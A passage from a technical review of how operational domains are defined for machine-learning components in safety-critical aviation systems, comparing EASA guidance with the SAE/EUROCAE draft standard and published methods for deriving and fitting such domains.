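Combinations of conditions are even harder to define. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that some ranges are evident, but that the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance. The landing aid's nine parameters form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and the helicopter model's 14 parameters form 364 groups of three. Reviewers could get through the landing aid's 36 pairs in a day, but they could hardly agree on numerical limits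 for its 84 groups of three.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* raises the more fundamental objection that the ODD concept is poorly defined, because people use it for both the conditions they ideally expect and the conditions engineers can actually specify. It adds that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well, which would mean that these projects usually start without a complete constituent ODD.

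The objection has some merit, but it conflates two tasks. Describing the conditions in which the camera will photograph runways is much easier than describing what every runway looks like in every image, which nobody can do. Parameters such as visibility, distance and brightness describe only the conditions. The tasks are harder to separate for parameters defined by meaning, such as "hard surface" or "visible markings". Defining these fully would require describing how they look, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

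Flight trials can provide statistical evidence that a review cannot provide. If the aid completes 1,000 independent approaches inside its constituent ODD without an unexplained failure, its true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the statistical rule of three. This estimate applies only to conditions like those of the trials.

More data will not necessarily reveal a missing parameter either. Stefani and colleagues interpret EASA's guidance as requiring proof that no critical gaps exist within the defined domain, but such a proof covers only the listed parameters. A data set could cover every combination of the landing aid's nine parameters without including a single snow-covered runway. Developers are more likely to find a missing parameter by studying failures inside the declared domain and looking for what they have in common.

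### Sending new requirements back to the system

Some limits in the constituent ODD have no source in the higher-level requirements. For example, the developer of the network set a blur limit of 3 pixels, although no system requirement mentioned blur. In aviation, such an addition is called a derived requirement. It deserves special attention because the people who assessed the system's safety did not know about it.

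EASA handles derived requirements from the learning process in two steps. Under objective DA-08, the applicant documents that all of them have reached the people responsible for the system and for its safety assessment. Under DA-09, the applicant documents that someone has validated them and determined how they affect the system requirements and the safety assessment. The distinction matters most when a supplier builds the ML constituent, because the supplier can pass on the requirements but only the company that designs the system can judge how they affect the aeroplane.

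EASA also wants reviewers to identify the function each derived requirement supports, so that they can assign it the right class of failure. The blur limit supports the display of guidance. If spray blurs the image too much, the pilot may lose the guidance, or may get false guidance if nothing detects the blur. The safety engineers have to consider both failures, because false guidance close to the ground is far more dangerous than a blank display.

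The numbers in the safety assessment may change too. Suppose the engineers assumed that component failures would make the guidance disappear once in 10,000 approaches, and that nothing else would. If water or insects blur the lens beyond 3 pixels once in 200 approaches, the guidance will disappear about fifty times as often as they assumed. They might coat the lens, move the camera to a better position or require an inspection before each flight. The developer of the network could not make any of these changes to the aeroplane or its procedures alone.

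An engineer can trace the visibility limit to its counterpart in the system OD. The limit still has to go back to the system level, because the network needs at least 8 km of visibility and the system is meant to work down to 5 km. The pilots who helped to write the ConOps should take part in the decision, since they can say how often they fly in visibilities between 5 and 8 km and whether an aid that goes blank in haze is still worth having.

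### Changes in EASA's wording

EASA gave the OD and the ODD more prominence as it revised its concept paper. Issue 01, from December 2021, has no separate section on them and covers requirements and architecture in about one page. The draft of Issue 02 adds a section on the OD and the ODD to a new chapter on "novel concepts", which also covers learning assurance, explainability and cooperation between humans and AI. The final Issue 02 keeps that section and covers requirements and architecture in about seven pages, which include objectives DA-02 to DA-09.

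EASA limited the draft to supervised learning and announced an extension to other kinds. The final version also covers unsupervised learning, which is why it includes the warning that such models make an ODD harder to define.

The rulemaking that followed is based on Issue 02, so that document's two domains are the natural starting point for NPA 2025-07, although EASA's public summary of the notice mentions neither. In September 2026, EASA wrote for an audience of Asia-Pacific authorities about evidence that a system works within its "declared operational domain", but left out the constituent's domain. This simplification is reasonable for officials preparing their first questions to an applicant, but an authority that considered only the operational domain would never ask about brightness or blur, which belong to the constituent's domain.

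According to a summary of its introduction in the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, still assigns the OD to the system and the more detailed ODD to the part that contains the AI, now called the "AI constituent". The new name fits the wider scope, which includes systems that reason from explicit knowledge and may have no training data. For these systems, the ODD would have to guide the choice of knowledge and scenarios as well as data.

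The blog post also reports that EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. An auditor who cannot trace a trained model's output to a written rule can at least establish that the model was operating within the declared limits. This is weaker evidence, because the output can be wrong even when the input is inside both domains. For example, the landing aid could put a runway corner in the wrong place at noon, in clear air and with a clean lens.

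## The SAE and EUROCAE drafts and their classes of data

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee separates the system from the ML constituent in much the same way as EASA. Its members have also developed a vocabulary for individual inputs, most of which appears in EASA's glossary too. Engineers can use it to say whether an image lies well inside a domain, at its edge, outside it, or inside only because the domain's definition omits a parameter.

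The committee's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is not freely available. Non-members could register to read it during a consultation in August and September 2025, which EUROCAE announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Other public information about the draft comes from the August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which covers Draft 7, and from papers by engineers who helped write the draft or have tried to apply it. The final text may differ.

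### From operating environment to model description

As Cappi and colleagues interpret the draft, people who know the operation well start by defining the system's "operating environment", the counterpart of the system OD. Machine-learning engineers then turn it into the MLCODD, the draft's name for the constituent ODD. Suppose a landing system has to work between -5 and 40 °C, in mist or full sun. A network that receives only images cannot use a temperature, so the engineers express the weather as ranges of contrast and brightness. They have to justify each translation and check how it affects the system-level parameters.

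Each parameter needs a recognised name and a definite type, either a continuous range or a list of categories. If there are too many parameters, the engineers look for dependencies that let them shorten the list. The landing aid's developer could leave out height, for example, because distance and angle already determine it. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) follows the same order, from system to constituent, for a drone detection system.

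The engineers then write data quality requirements for the parameters and build the data sets. The draft calls for traceability in both directions, so that a team can find parts of the domain without images and images outside the domain.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* lists the ODD among the requirements for the ML constituent, alongside performance, numerical stability and robustness. On the test data, the average error must stay below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. The developers also require a 99 per cent probability that the average error over the "ODD population", meaning every possible input inside the ODD, is within 5 per cent of the test result. This allows an average error of up to 3.15 per cent. Because the ODD defines the population to which the accuracy figure applies, the developers would have to establish the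 figure again if they extended the ODD to higher altitudes, even if the model were unchanged.

After training, the developers produce the ML model description (MLMD), from which other engineers build the version that runs on the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the MLMD must define every mathematical operation in the model and how the operations fit together. It leaves out anything that mattered only for training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step. The MLMD completely specifies what to compute, but programmers cannot use it to tell whether the result is a runway corner.

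Valot and colleagues also show how to calculate how much the conversion can be allowed to change the output. Suppose the landing aid's network must place each corner within 5 pixels of its true position, and its largest error on the test images is 4.2 pixels. The converted model may then move a corner by up to 0.8 pixels on any of those images, because the two errors add up to at most 5. The engineers need to compare the two versions on images from the whole constituent ODD, because images taken at noon would not show how much the output changes at dusk.

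*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela, adds a third domain, the MLMODD, for the model alone. Kaakai co-chairs the EUROCAE working group, and the paper presents its approach as a cornerstone of the future standard. Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD as the portion of the operational domain that engineers allocate to a lower level of the design, as they do with requirements. The ML constituent has one ODD, and each model inside it has its own, which may be smaller.

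If the landing aid's network performed poorly on images with an average brightness below 60, software elsewhere in the ML constituent could brighten images between 40 and 60 before passing them to the network. The constituent's domain would still start at a brightness of 40, but the model's would start at 60.

| Meaning | EASA's term | Terms in the draft and papers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the whole system | Operational domain (OD) | Operating environment, system OD or system-level ODD |
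| The part that holds the model | AI/ML constituent | ML constituent (MLC) |
| Conditions for that part | Operational design domain (ODD) | MLCODD |
| Conditions for the model alone | Included in the ODD | MLMODD |
| Properties the data must have | Data quality requirements | Data quality requirements |
| Full specification of the trained model | Related to objective IMP-04 | ML model description (MLMD) |
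| The model on the aircraft | Inference model | Deployed model or target model |

The similarity is deliberate. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2023) wrote that the committee was partly trying to align its document with EASA's, and that EASA was actively participating. Even so, an engineer who reads "ODD" in a committee member's paper has to check whether it refers to the system, the constituent or the model.

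The two bodies also define the boundary of the ML constituent slightly differently. Pai treated the constituent as practically equivalent to an item. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE allowed it to contain several items or to be only part of one. If the landing aid's image processing, network and path calculation were all in one program, for example, the ML constituent would be part of that program. EASA defines the constituent as a group of items, which covers only the first case.

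### Scope and assurance levels

The first issue of the standard will cover supervised learning with models that do not adapt in service. It will apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. Information security and human factors are out of scope, and the committee plans separate reports on them. A second issue should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

Applicants still have to assess the hazards of each function first, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment leads to too high an assurance level. The highest level allowed for aircraft is C. Air traffic software has two other scales, the software assurance level (SWAL), from 1 to 4, and the assurance level (AL), from 1 to 6. Level 1 is the most demanding on both.

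| | EASA, Issue 02 | ARP6983/ED-324, Draft 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Supervised, or unsupervised up to level D | Supervised |
| Aircraft | Up to level C | Up to level C |
| Air traffic, SWAL scale | Up to SWAL 3 | Up to SWAL 2 |
| Air traffic, AL scale | Up to AL 4 | Up to AL 3 |

Valot and colleagues describe both documents as limited to functions whose failure would be major or minor. That is a fair summary for aircraft, but EASA's limit for air traffic systems is stricter. EASA will initially reject an ML constituent that contains any item at SWAL 1 or 2, or at AL 1, 2 or 3. AL 3 normally corresponds to level C on an aircraft, where EASA would consider machine learning at that level. The reasons EASA gives for its limits apply equally to aircraft and air traffic systems, so they do not explain the difference. An air traffic provider with an AL 3 system could follow the finished standard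 and still not get EASA's acceptance.

Because the draft is restricted to supervised learning, the standard can also cover only part of a design. The helicopter's developers added a second model, trained without labels, to detect unusual inputs to the weight estimator. They placed this model outside the ML constituent and noted that the draft does not cover unsupervised learning.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It has already agreed on a method of compliance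 for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising levels to pilots. The function is at level D, and the company's submission described its ODD.

### How to describe a parameter

Like EASA, Kaakai and colleagues give each parameter a range and, where relevant, a distribution, which they tie to a particular period. They also group parameters as environmental, operational or system health.

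Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as wind, dust or ice. The paper also puts brightness, contrast and blur in this group, though including blur is debatable when engine vibration causes it. Operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch, describe what the aircraft is doing. Health parameters specify whether the system must keep working as equipment wears out or fails.

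The landing aid has environmental parameters, such as visibility, and operational ones, such as glide path, but no health parameters. Its documents therefore don't specify whether the network should still work when the camera has lost a column of pixels or when five years of sunlight have yellowed the lens cover. The brightness and blur limits would not reliably catch either fault, because a missing column hardly changes the average brightness and a yellowed cover can leave edges sharp.

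Road-vehicle engineers usually build and test a domain through scenarios, for example a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Kaakai and colleagues start from data instead, because a learning algorithm infers the function from data. In their view, the new task for aviation is turning the description of operating conditions into a training data set.

They also argue that aviation cannot simply adopt the road standards. Regulators work differently in the two sectors, aviation demands stricter assurance, and any new standard has to fit existing rules and established methods of safety assessment. These are good reasons for a separate aviation standard, but they don't show that scenarios are a worse way to define a domain. The stronger argument for ranges is that a computer can compare each of 10,000 images with a list of them, whereas a scenario such as "approach in gusty wind" must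 first be translated into ranges.

Scenarios preserve the order of events, which a list of ranges loses. Near the ground in a crosswind, a pilot swings the nose from pointing into the wind to pointing along the runway. Every image during this manoeuvre may lie within the permitted angles, even if the corner positions the network outputs jump about as the view rotates. Cappi and colleagues use this manoeuvre as an example and recommend defining scenarios as well as ranges. In aviation, then, ranges mainly organise the data, and the scenarios in the ConOps still help to find the conditions and test the result.

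### One input for each class

The next table lists the definitions of Kaakai and colleagues alongside those in EASA's glossary. Any condition that an example does not mention is well inside the landing aid's constituent ODD.

| Class | Kaakai and colleagues | EASA | Landing-aid input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD's distribution, and correct under the requirements | Inside the ODD, and not an inlier, a singular point, an edge case or a corner case | Visibility 12 km, runway 3 km away, clean lens |
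| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | A rare value of one parameter | Glide path of 4.5 degrees |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Rare values of at least two parameters | Glide path of 4.5 degrees and brightness of 40 |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters at their limits in a combination outside the intended function | A corner case outside the intended function, and so outside the ODD | Visibility 8 km, runway 5 km away |
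| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Outside the range of at least one parameter | Spray on the lens, blur of 7 pixels |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD because of a data error | The same | Image taken at 4.5 nautical miles but recorded as 4.5 km |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as described, but outside it if the description included a missing parameter | The same | Runway under fresh snow |
| Out of distribution | No separate class | From a different distribution than the training data | Images from a hazy airfield, for a network trained where haze is rare |
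| Out of sample | Inside the model's domain and met in operation, but not used in learning | Unseen during development and processed in operation | An image inside the domain from a flight after approval |

The committee may have changed its list since 2023. A year later, Cappi and colleagues reported that the draft's taxonomy also includes "singularity", which the earlier paper does not define.

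An input's class depends on the domain it is compared with. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with an ML constituent used during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from -1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little data from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and -1,300 feet is then a corner case for the constituent and an outlier for the model. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and their data are also outliers. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, the specified domain is wrong and they should raise its speed limit, for example to Mach 0.5.

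#### Extreme values and rare values

The committee defines an edge case as a value on the boundary of the domain, while EASA defines it as a value that seldom occurs. A glide path of 4.5 degrees meets both definitions, because it is the upper limit and the chosen airfields have paths of 3.0 to 3.5 degrees. Visibility of 8 km is on the boundary but common at an airfield with haze on most mornings, so there it is an edge case only by the committee's definition. An average brightness of 205, with a low sun ahead, may be rare but is below the limit of 215, so it would be an edge case only by EASA's definition.

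The definition of "edge case" affects which images a team collects. The team can look for boundary values to test whether the network still works at its declared limits, or for rare values to find conditions with few training examples anywhere in the range. The landing aid needs both, so a requirement to "cover all edge cases" should specify which kind it covers.

The 2023 paper defines a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case. But it also treats the classes as separate and places feasible corner cases at the vertices of the domain, so the intended number is probably two or more.

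Even a simple domain has many corners. The helicopter model has 14 parameters with two limits each, which gives 2^14, or 16,384, corners at a single moment. Many of these must be impossible in flight, such as top speed with no engine power. Someone who knows helicopters has to identify those before the team can decide which corners to test.

The term "infeasible" can be misleading, however, and engineers should not assume that an infeasible corner case will never occur. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a stationary aeroplane about to take off at 15,000 feet, which cannot happen because there are no runways at that altitude. But the landing aid's infeasible corner case, with 8 km visibility and the runway 5 km away, occurs on every straight approach in that visibility. It is outside the domain because the distance may be at most half the visibility. It also isn't a corner case by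 EASA's definition, since being 5 km from a runway is not rare.

#### Errors that put data on the wrong side

An inlier looks harmless because its recorded values are all permitted. In the landing aid's example, an image taken at 4.5 nautical miles (8.3 km) is well beyond the 5 km limit, but the unit error makes it appear to be a valid example from 4.5 km. The runway in it is little more than half the width expected at 4.5 km. The team would overestimate how many images it has from that distance. In flight, the same error could make a distance check accept an image it should reject. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs, such as the recorded distance and one derived from satellite navigation.

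Some unit errors do not create an inlier in EASA's sense. If the developer records 2 nautical miles as 2 km, the value is wrong, but the true distance of 3.7 km is also inside the domain, so this is an ordinary accuracy error. A check on the domain's limits would find neither this error nor an inlier.

The opposite mistake is to exclude data that the network could handle. An image of a runway 1 km away in 6 km visibility is an outlier, although the runway keeps more of its contrast than on some permitted approaches. If the domain included a parameter for the runway's contrast, and there were enough hazy images for training, the image might become nominal. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers and revise the domain where necessary, during testing and after the system enters service.

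### Outside a range or out of distribution

The visibility for an image is enough to tell whether it is out of range, but it is harder to tell whether the image is out of distribution, because a single photograph taken in 9 km visibility could come from an airfield that is usually hazy or one that is usually clear.

Suppose 2 per cent of the landing aid's training images show visibility between 8 and 10 km, and the rest show clearer air. The network misses the corners in 3 per cent of the hazy images and 0.5 per cent of the clear ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.55 per cent. The operator then moves the aeroplane to an airfield where 60 per cent of approaches are in this haze. The failure rate rises to 2 per cent, although every image is still within every range and the network has not changed.

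The glossary definition of generalisation in EASA's concept paper assumes that unseen data come from the same distribution as the training data. The 0.55 per cent test result therefore doesn't apply to the hazy airfield, even though the constituent ODD permits its weather. To rely on that result, the applicant has to compare the distribution of conditions in service with the distribution in the data.

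Data can also be in distribution but out of range. If the team trained the network on images with visibility down to 5 km and later raised the minimum to 8 km, the images with visibility between 5 and 8 km would still resemble the training data but lie outside the constituent ODD. Kaakai and colleagues require training data to exclude outliers, inliers and novelties, so the team would have to remove these images. A developer who wants to train beyond the conditions of use can instead widen the domain, as the landing aid's developer did for the glide path.

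"Out of sample" has a narrower meaning here than in most of statistics, where it usually includes test data. EASA counts test data as in sample because the developer uses them before approval. Out-of-sample images are the ones the network receives in service, and most of them should be ordinary. They matter because the applicant has to predict the network's performance on them without having seen any.

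### Which part of the system handles an input

Kaakai and colleagues use the classes to analyse what could go wrong and which part of the design should respond. Inside its own domain, the model may perform poorly on inputs the developers already know about, or in a region that testing covered too thinly. The system could recognise these and switch to another function. At the edges and corners, the model may malfunction, so Kaakai and colleagues suggest monitoring for extreme values.

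If an input is inside the constituent's domain but outside the model's, the model must not receive it, and other software in the constituent has to deal with it. In the earlier example, that software would brighten an image with an average brightness of 50. The surrounding system has to intercept any input outside the constituent's domain, such as the image with 7 pixels of blur, before it reaches the constituent.

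The helicopter's developers appear to have done this differently, because they put the check for inputs outside the ODD inside the ML constituent. The check marks the weight estimate as invalid if the model's inputs are out of range. In the terms of Kaakai and colleagues, the check's limits are those of the model's domain, so the two designs are compatible. EASA is more permissive, because it expects functions that let the ML constituent keep delivering its intended behaviour even when inputs are outside its ODD. An applicant who follows both documents should specify which domain each check protects. Otherwise, two suppliers may each assume that the other is checking for blur.

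### Novelties

A novelty such as the image of the snow-covered runway passes every check on the listed parameters. It may even count as nominal data under EASA's definition, which does not exclude novelties.

In the take-off example of Kaakai and colleagues, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aeroplane at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot distinguish this from a slower take-off in colder air. In the example, an input at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet gets the response meant for Mach 0.225. These figures must be schematic, because temperature alone could cause such a large shift only if the air were at about 190 °C, but smaller errors of this kind are plausible.

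Whether snow is a novelty for the landing aid depends on what its designers intended. If they never meant the aid to work on snow, adding the missing surface parameter makes the image an outlier. If they did, the image belongs in the domain and the training set has too few snowy images. EASA classes both a poorly defined ODD and poor coverage of the ODD as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge, but the remedies differ. More images of dry runways would help with neither problem, and images of snowy runways would help only if the aid is meant to work on snow.

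Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelties during operation. They reason that engineers would already have defined a parameter for any condition they could detect. This holds for checks on named parameters, but it assumes that engineers can name everything a detector might react to. A detector that compares whole images with the training data might flag a snowy runway as unusual even if nobody had thought of snow, which is one reason to consider such detectors.

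The system may also catch the resulting errors. If the network mistook two hedges for the sides of the runway, it might report a runway 90 m wide, and a simple check on the output could reject that. But if snow along one side made the whole runway appear 5 m further left, the reported shape would be normal and the check would accept it.

Kaakai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a thorough search for parameters during development. Testing and expert review may reveal some missing parameters before approval, and operators' records may reveal others later. EASA allows an applicant to add a novelty to the ODD after analysis, under a policy for upgrading the domain. For the landing aid, that would mean collecting and labelling images of snowy runways, retraining the network and testing it again. Until then, the operator would need an instruction not to use the aid on snow.

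## Methods for deriving the constituent's domain

EASA leaves finding the constituent's parameters to the applicant, but researchers have published several methods for doing this. Some start from the system's documents, others from recorded data or from scenarios written by experts.

### Working down from the concept of operations

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, divides the work into five steps: the ConOps, the system OD, a breakdown of the system's functions, the constituent ODD, and the choice of the constituent's inputs and architecture. Each step uses the documents from earlier steps. The test case is PYCASX, a program that advises pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its neural networks replace tables of precalculated advice that need too much memory for current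 aircraft computers.

Their ConOps also covers the existing system and the reason for changing it. For PYCASX, it specifies that both aircraft broadcast their position, speed and altitude through a radio system called ADS-B, and that the pilot checks whether a recommended manoeuvre is safe before flying it.

Werner and colleagues write the system OD as a table, in a format adapted from the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503. Each row gives a parameter, its value and unit, and either "include" or "exclude". The rows are grouped into scenery (such as the class of airspace), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (the aircraft). To find the parameters, the team divided the airspace into six layers, a technique from road-traffic research, and applied this model to the ConOps. They then refined the values using the relevant standards. The finished table has 37 rows. It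 includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather.

The format treats any parameter missing from the table as having no effect on the system. Someone has to check this assumption, because a developer who forgot about rain would produce the same table as one who had shown that rain makes no difference.

The third step separates the functions that use machine learning from those that do not. In PYCASX, conventional parts detect other aircraft and alert the pilot, and only the choice of manoeuvre needs neural networks. One ML constituent, VCAS, recommends climbs and descents, and another, HCAS, recommends turns. They learn from different data, so each needs its own ODD.

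#### From the system's table to the constituent's

The developers now check whether each parameter in the system OD matters to the constituent's function. They drop latitude, because two aircraft on a collision course present the same problem over Spain as over Norway. They keep the flight rules, although the network never receives them as an input, because pilots flying by instruments behave differently from pilots flying by sight and the data must include both.

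The next step is to convert the remaining parameters into quantities the network takes as input. VCAS uses the difference in altitude between the aircraft rather than the altitude of each. The system OD limits vertical speed to 5,000 feet per minute, and VCAS looks at most 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft can therefore close a vertical gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time, which is the limit in the VCAS table. For HCAS, two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each cover a combined 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 122,000 feet. This is the greatest distance in the HCAS table and also the minimum radio range in the system OD. An engineer who raised the speed limit could see from these calculations that the distance range and the radio range had to increase too.

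The constituent's table has two extra columns, which give each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies it. It also has a fourth group of rows for effects from the rest of the system, such as satellite positioning errors. To check for missing parameters, the team drew a diagram of an encounter, showing each aircraft and its properties. From this, they added the pilot's reaction time, which was not in the system OD.

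They then set the reaction time to zero seconds, following earlier research, and assumed that satellite positioning had no error. Taken literally, these values put every encounter with a human pilot outside the domain. The search found the right parameter, but a developer would need a realistic value before using the domain for a real aircraft.

The distribution column is also mostly empty. Werner and colleagues filled it in only for constants and would add the rest after collecting the data. This order is risky because a data set will always match a distribution copied from it. The landing aid's developer could avoid this by taking the distribution of visibility from the airfields' weather records before looking at the images.

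The format cannot express ranges that depend on each other, or changes over time. For the landing aid, it could not record the rule that limits the distance to half the visibility. Werner and colleagues leave this problem to future versions of the format.

Even so, the table is clearly better than a bare list of ranges. For the same task, a research consortium called MLEAP defined an ODD that consisted only of six ranges. Werner and colleagues point out that this ODD doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the data unnoticed. Their description of it also shows why a column for units is useful. They give the speed limit as 1,200 feet per minute, which is about 12 knots, but the unit must be feet per second.

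Werner and colleagues checked their results against 11 requirements taken from five EASA objectives. They judged that they met eight completely and three partly, and the missing distributions were one of the shortfalls. The check shows that the required documents exist, but not whether the domain is correct, since they did not train or test a network with it.

The ODD has limited influence on the constituent's architecture. It determines which conditions the data must reflect, but not the type of data, and it affects the choice of network only through that data. The landing aid's ODD would be compatible with several kinds of network, so developers have to choose between them based on the function, the performance requirements and the results of experiments.

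### Fitting the domain to recorded data

Werner and colleagues warn against generating an ODD from a data set alone, because the data may not represent the real operating environment. They also find it unclear whether EASA would allow it. Yet four of Werner's co-authors, Christensen and colleagues, had proposed such a method a month earlier in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They want to capture connections between parameters that experts can hardly write down in advance. They also want a procedure that returns the same domain regardless of the order of the records, which they say Kaakai and colleagues' earlier work does not provide.

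Each record is a point in a space with one axis per parameter. The developer separates records of intended operation from records known to be outside the domain, and sets some of the former aside for later. Records too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish are merged into one. Each remaining record of intended operation becomes an "anchor", which lends support to the conditions around it. The support that anchor i gives to a point x, called its affinity, is

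αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

Here xₖ is the value of parameter k at the point, xᵢₖ is its value at the anchor, and σᵢₖ is the width of the anchor's influence along that axis. The affinity is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 one width away and 0.01 three widths away. The contributions of all the anchors combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two anchors with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

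The widths come from the spacing of the data. Let d be the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, and let dᵢₖ be the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour along axis k. Apart from a tiny minimum that keeps the arithmetic stable, the width follows from

σᵢₖ² = d² × ln N × exp(−dᵢₖ / d)

With 1,000 anchors and a single parameter, an anchor at the median distance from its neighbour has a width of 1.6d. If the neighbour is five times as far away, the width shrinks to 0.2d, so an isolated record supports only a small region around itself.

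If the affinity at a point known to be outside the domain exceeds a chosen limit, such as 0.01, the program narrows the anchor that contributes most and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. The developer then uses the records set aside earlier to choose a threshold, the minimum affinity for inclusion in the domain. With 999 such records and a 5 per cent tolerance for wrongly excluding good ones, the threshold is the 50th lowest affinity among them. A new record from the same source then has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below it. The method gives no matching guarantee against including conditions that should be outside the domain.

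#### How well the method recovers a known domain

A simpler way to fit a domain is to draw the convex hull, the shape an elastic sheet would take if stretched tightly around all the points, which fills in any holes and hollows. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with the hull on invented domains with 1,000 anchors each. They measured overlap as the area shared by the fitted and true regions divided by their combined area. For a banana-shaped domain, the overlap was 0.78 with their method and 0.34 with the hull. For two separate discs, it was 0.86 with their method and 0.49 with the hull.

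Established statistical methods did at least as well as the new method. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, was slightly better at ranking test points on all five invented domains. The reasons to use the new method are therefore its repeatability and explicit handling of excluded points, rather than its accuracy.

Dependent parameters are also harder to capture than the method's purpose might suggest, because each anchor's influence is aligned with the axes. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.92 for a narrow band parallel to an axis and 0.74 for a steeply slanted band. The landing aid's rule about half the visibility produces a similarly slanted boundary.

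For a more realistic test, the researchers used VCAS and HCAS with states recorded in earlier experiments. They knew the true domains, which were simple ranges. For VCAS, for example, these were altitude differences up to 3,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 3,000 feet per minute and times up to 40 seconds. In the table, precision is the share of accepted test points that are in the domain, and recall is the share of points in the domain that the method accepts.

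| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the true domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Recall with a 10% tolerance for wrong exclusions | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method rarely accepted a point outside the true domain, but missed about 35 to 54 per cent of the points inside it. In a separate test, the researchers excluded the most dangerous VCAS encounters, those with less than about 300 feet of vertical separation and 8 seconds to go. The convex hull accepted 54.7 per cent of the points in this region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent once it had records marking the region as excluded.

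#### Does a fitted domain only certify the gaps?

Suppose the landing aid's developer has no images from twilight. A domain fitted to the images would exclude twilight, so the data set would appear to cover the domain completely. The calculation used to fit the domain would make this gap in the data look like a justified boundary.

In the VCAS results, recall was low because the recorded states never reached large parts of the true domain. Recall was 63 per cent with either 5,000 or 622,110 anchors, so more records of the same kind would not have helped. Christensen and colleagues prove that the fitted region approaches the true domain as the number of records grows, but their proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the whole true domain, which rules out such gaps.

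They concede much of the objection, accepting that the fitted domain reflects where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. It omits valid conditions that are missing from the records and includes recorded unsafe conditions unless someone marks them. They therefore offer the result as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case, to support experts rather than replace them. They also regard leaving out conditions with little data as cautious. This is true of the landing aid, since a display that goes blank at twilight is safer than one that shows a guess.

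This answer is adequate only if the developer also has an ODD written independently of the data. The developer can then collect more images for the region inside the written ODD but outside the fitted one, or narrow the domain. Christensen and colleagues propose using such comparisons to focus the expert review under objective DA-07. However, the comparison cannot reveal a parameter that nobody recorded. If snow cover was not recorded, for example, an approach to a snow-covered runway would become another anchor.

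### Translating scenarios into properties of an image

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid and colleagues translate physical conditions into limits on camera images for a ground-based system that protects sensitive areas from drones. Radar scans the area but classifies small objects poorly, so a neural network detects drones in camera images.

Experts first wrote operational scenarios meant to cover the full range of conditions. In one, it is 2 pm on a clear winter day in a European town. A drone half a metre across enters from the left, 450 m away, and approaches at 1 m per second with the sun in view. The team turned the elements of these scenarios into limits for the system, and then into limits for the image, which form the MLCODD. They list the system limits and image limits separately, so the pairs below are an interpretation.

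| System domain | MLCODD |
|---|---|
| Drones 0.5 to 1 m in size | Objects of 20 to 400 px², 95% of them no larger than 100 px² |
| Drones entering or leaving from any side | Positions spread uniformly over the image |
| Urban, suburban or rural surroundings | Main patterns in the image with wavelengths above 20 pixels, from clear sky to grass |
| 6 am to 10 pm, sunny to slightly cloudy | Average brightness within a set range (no figures given) |
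| Drones with two or four rotors | No corresponding limit given |

The translation complicates tracing because the limit on size in the image depends on both the drone's size and its distance. A drone 1 m across and 800 m away looks as large as one 0.5 m across and 400 m away.

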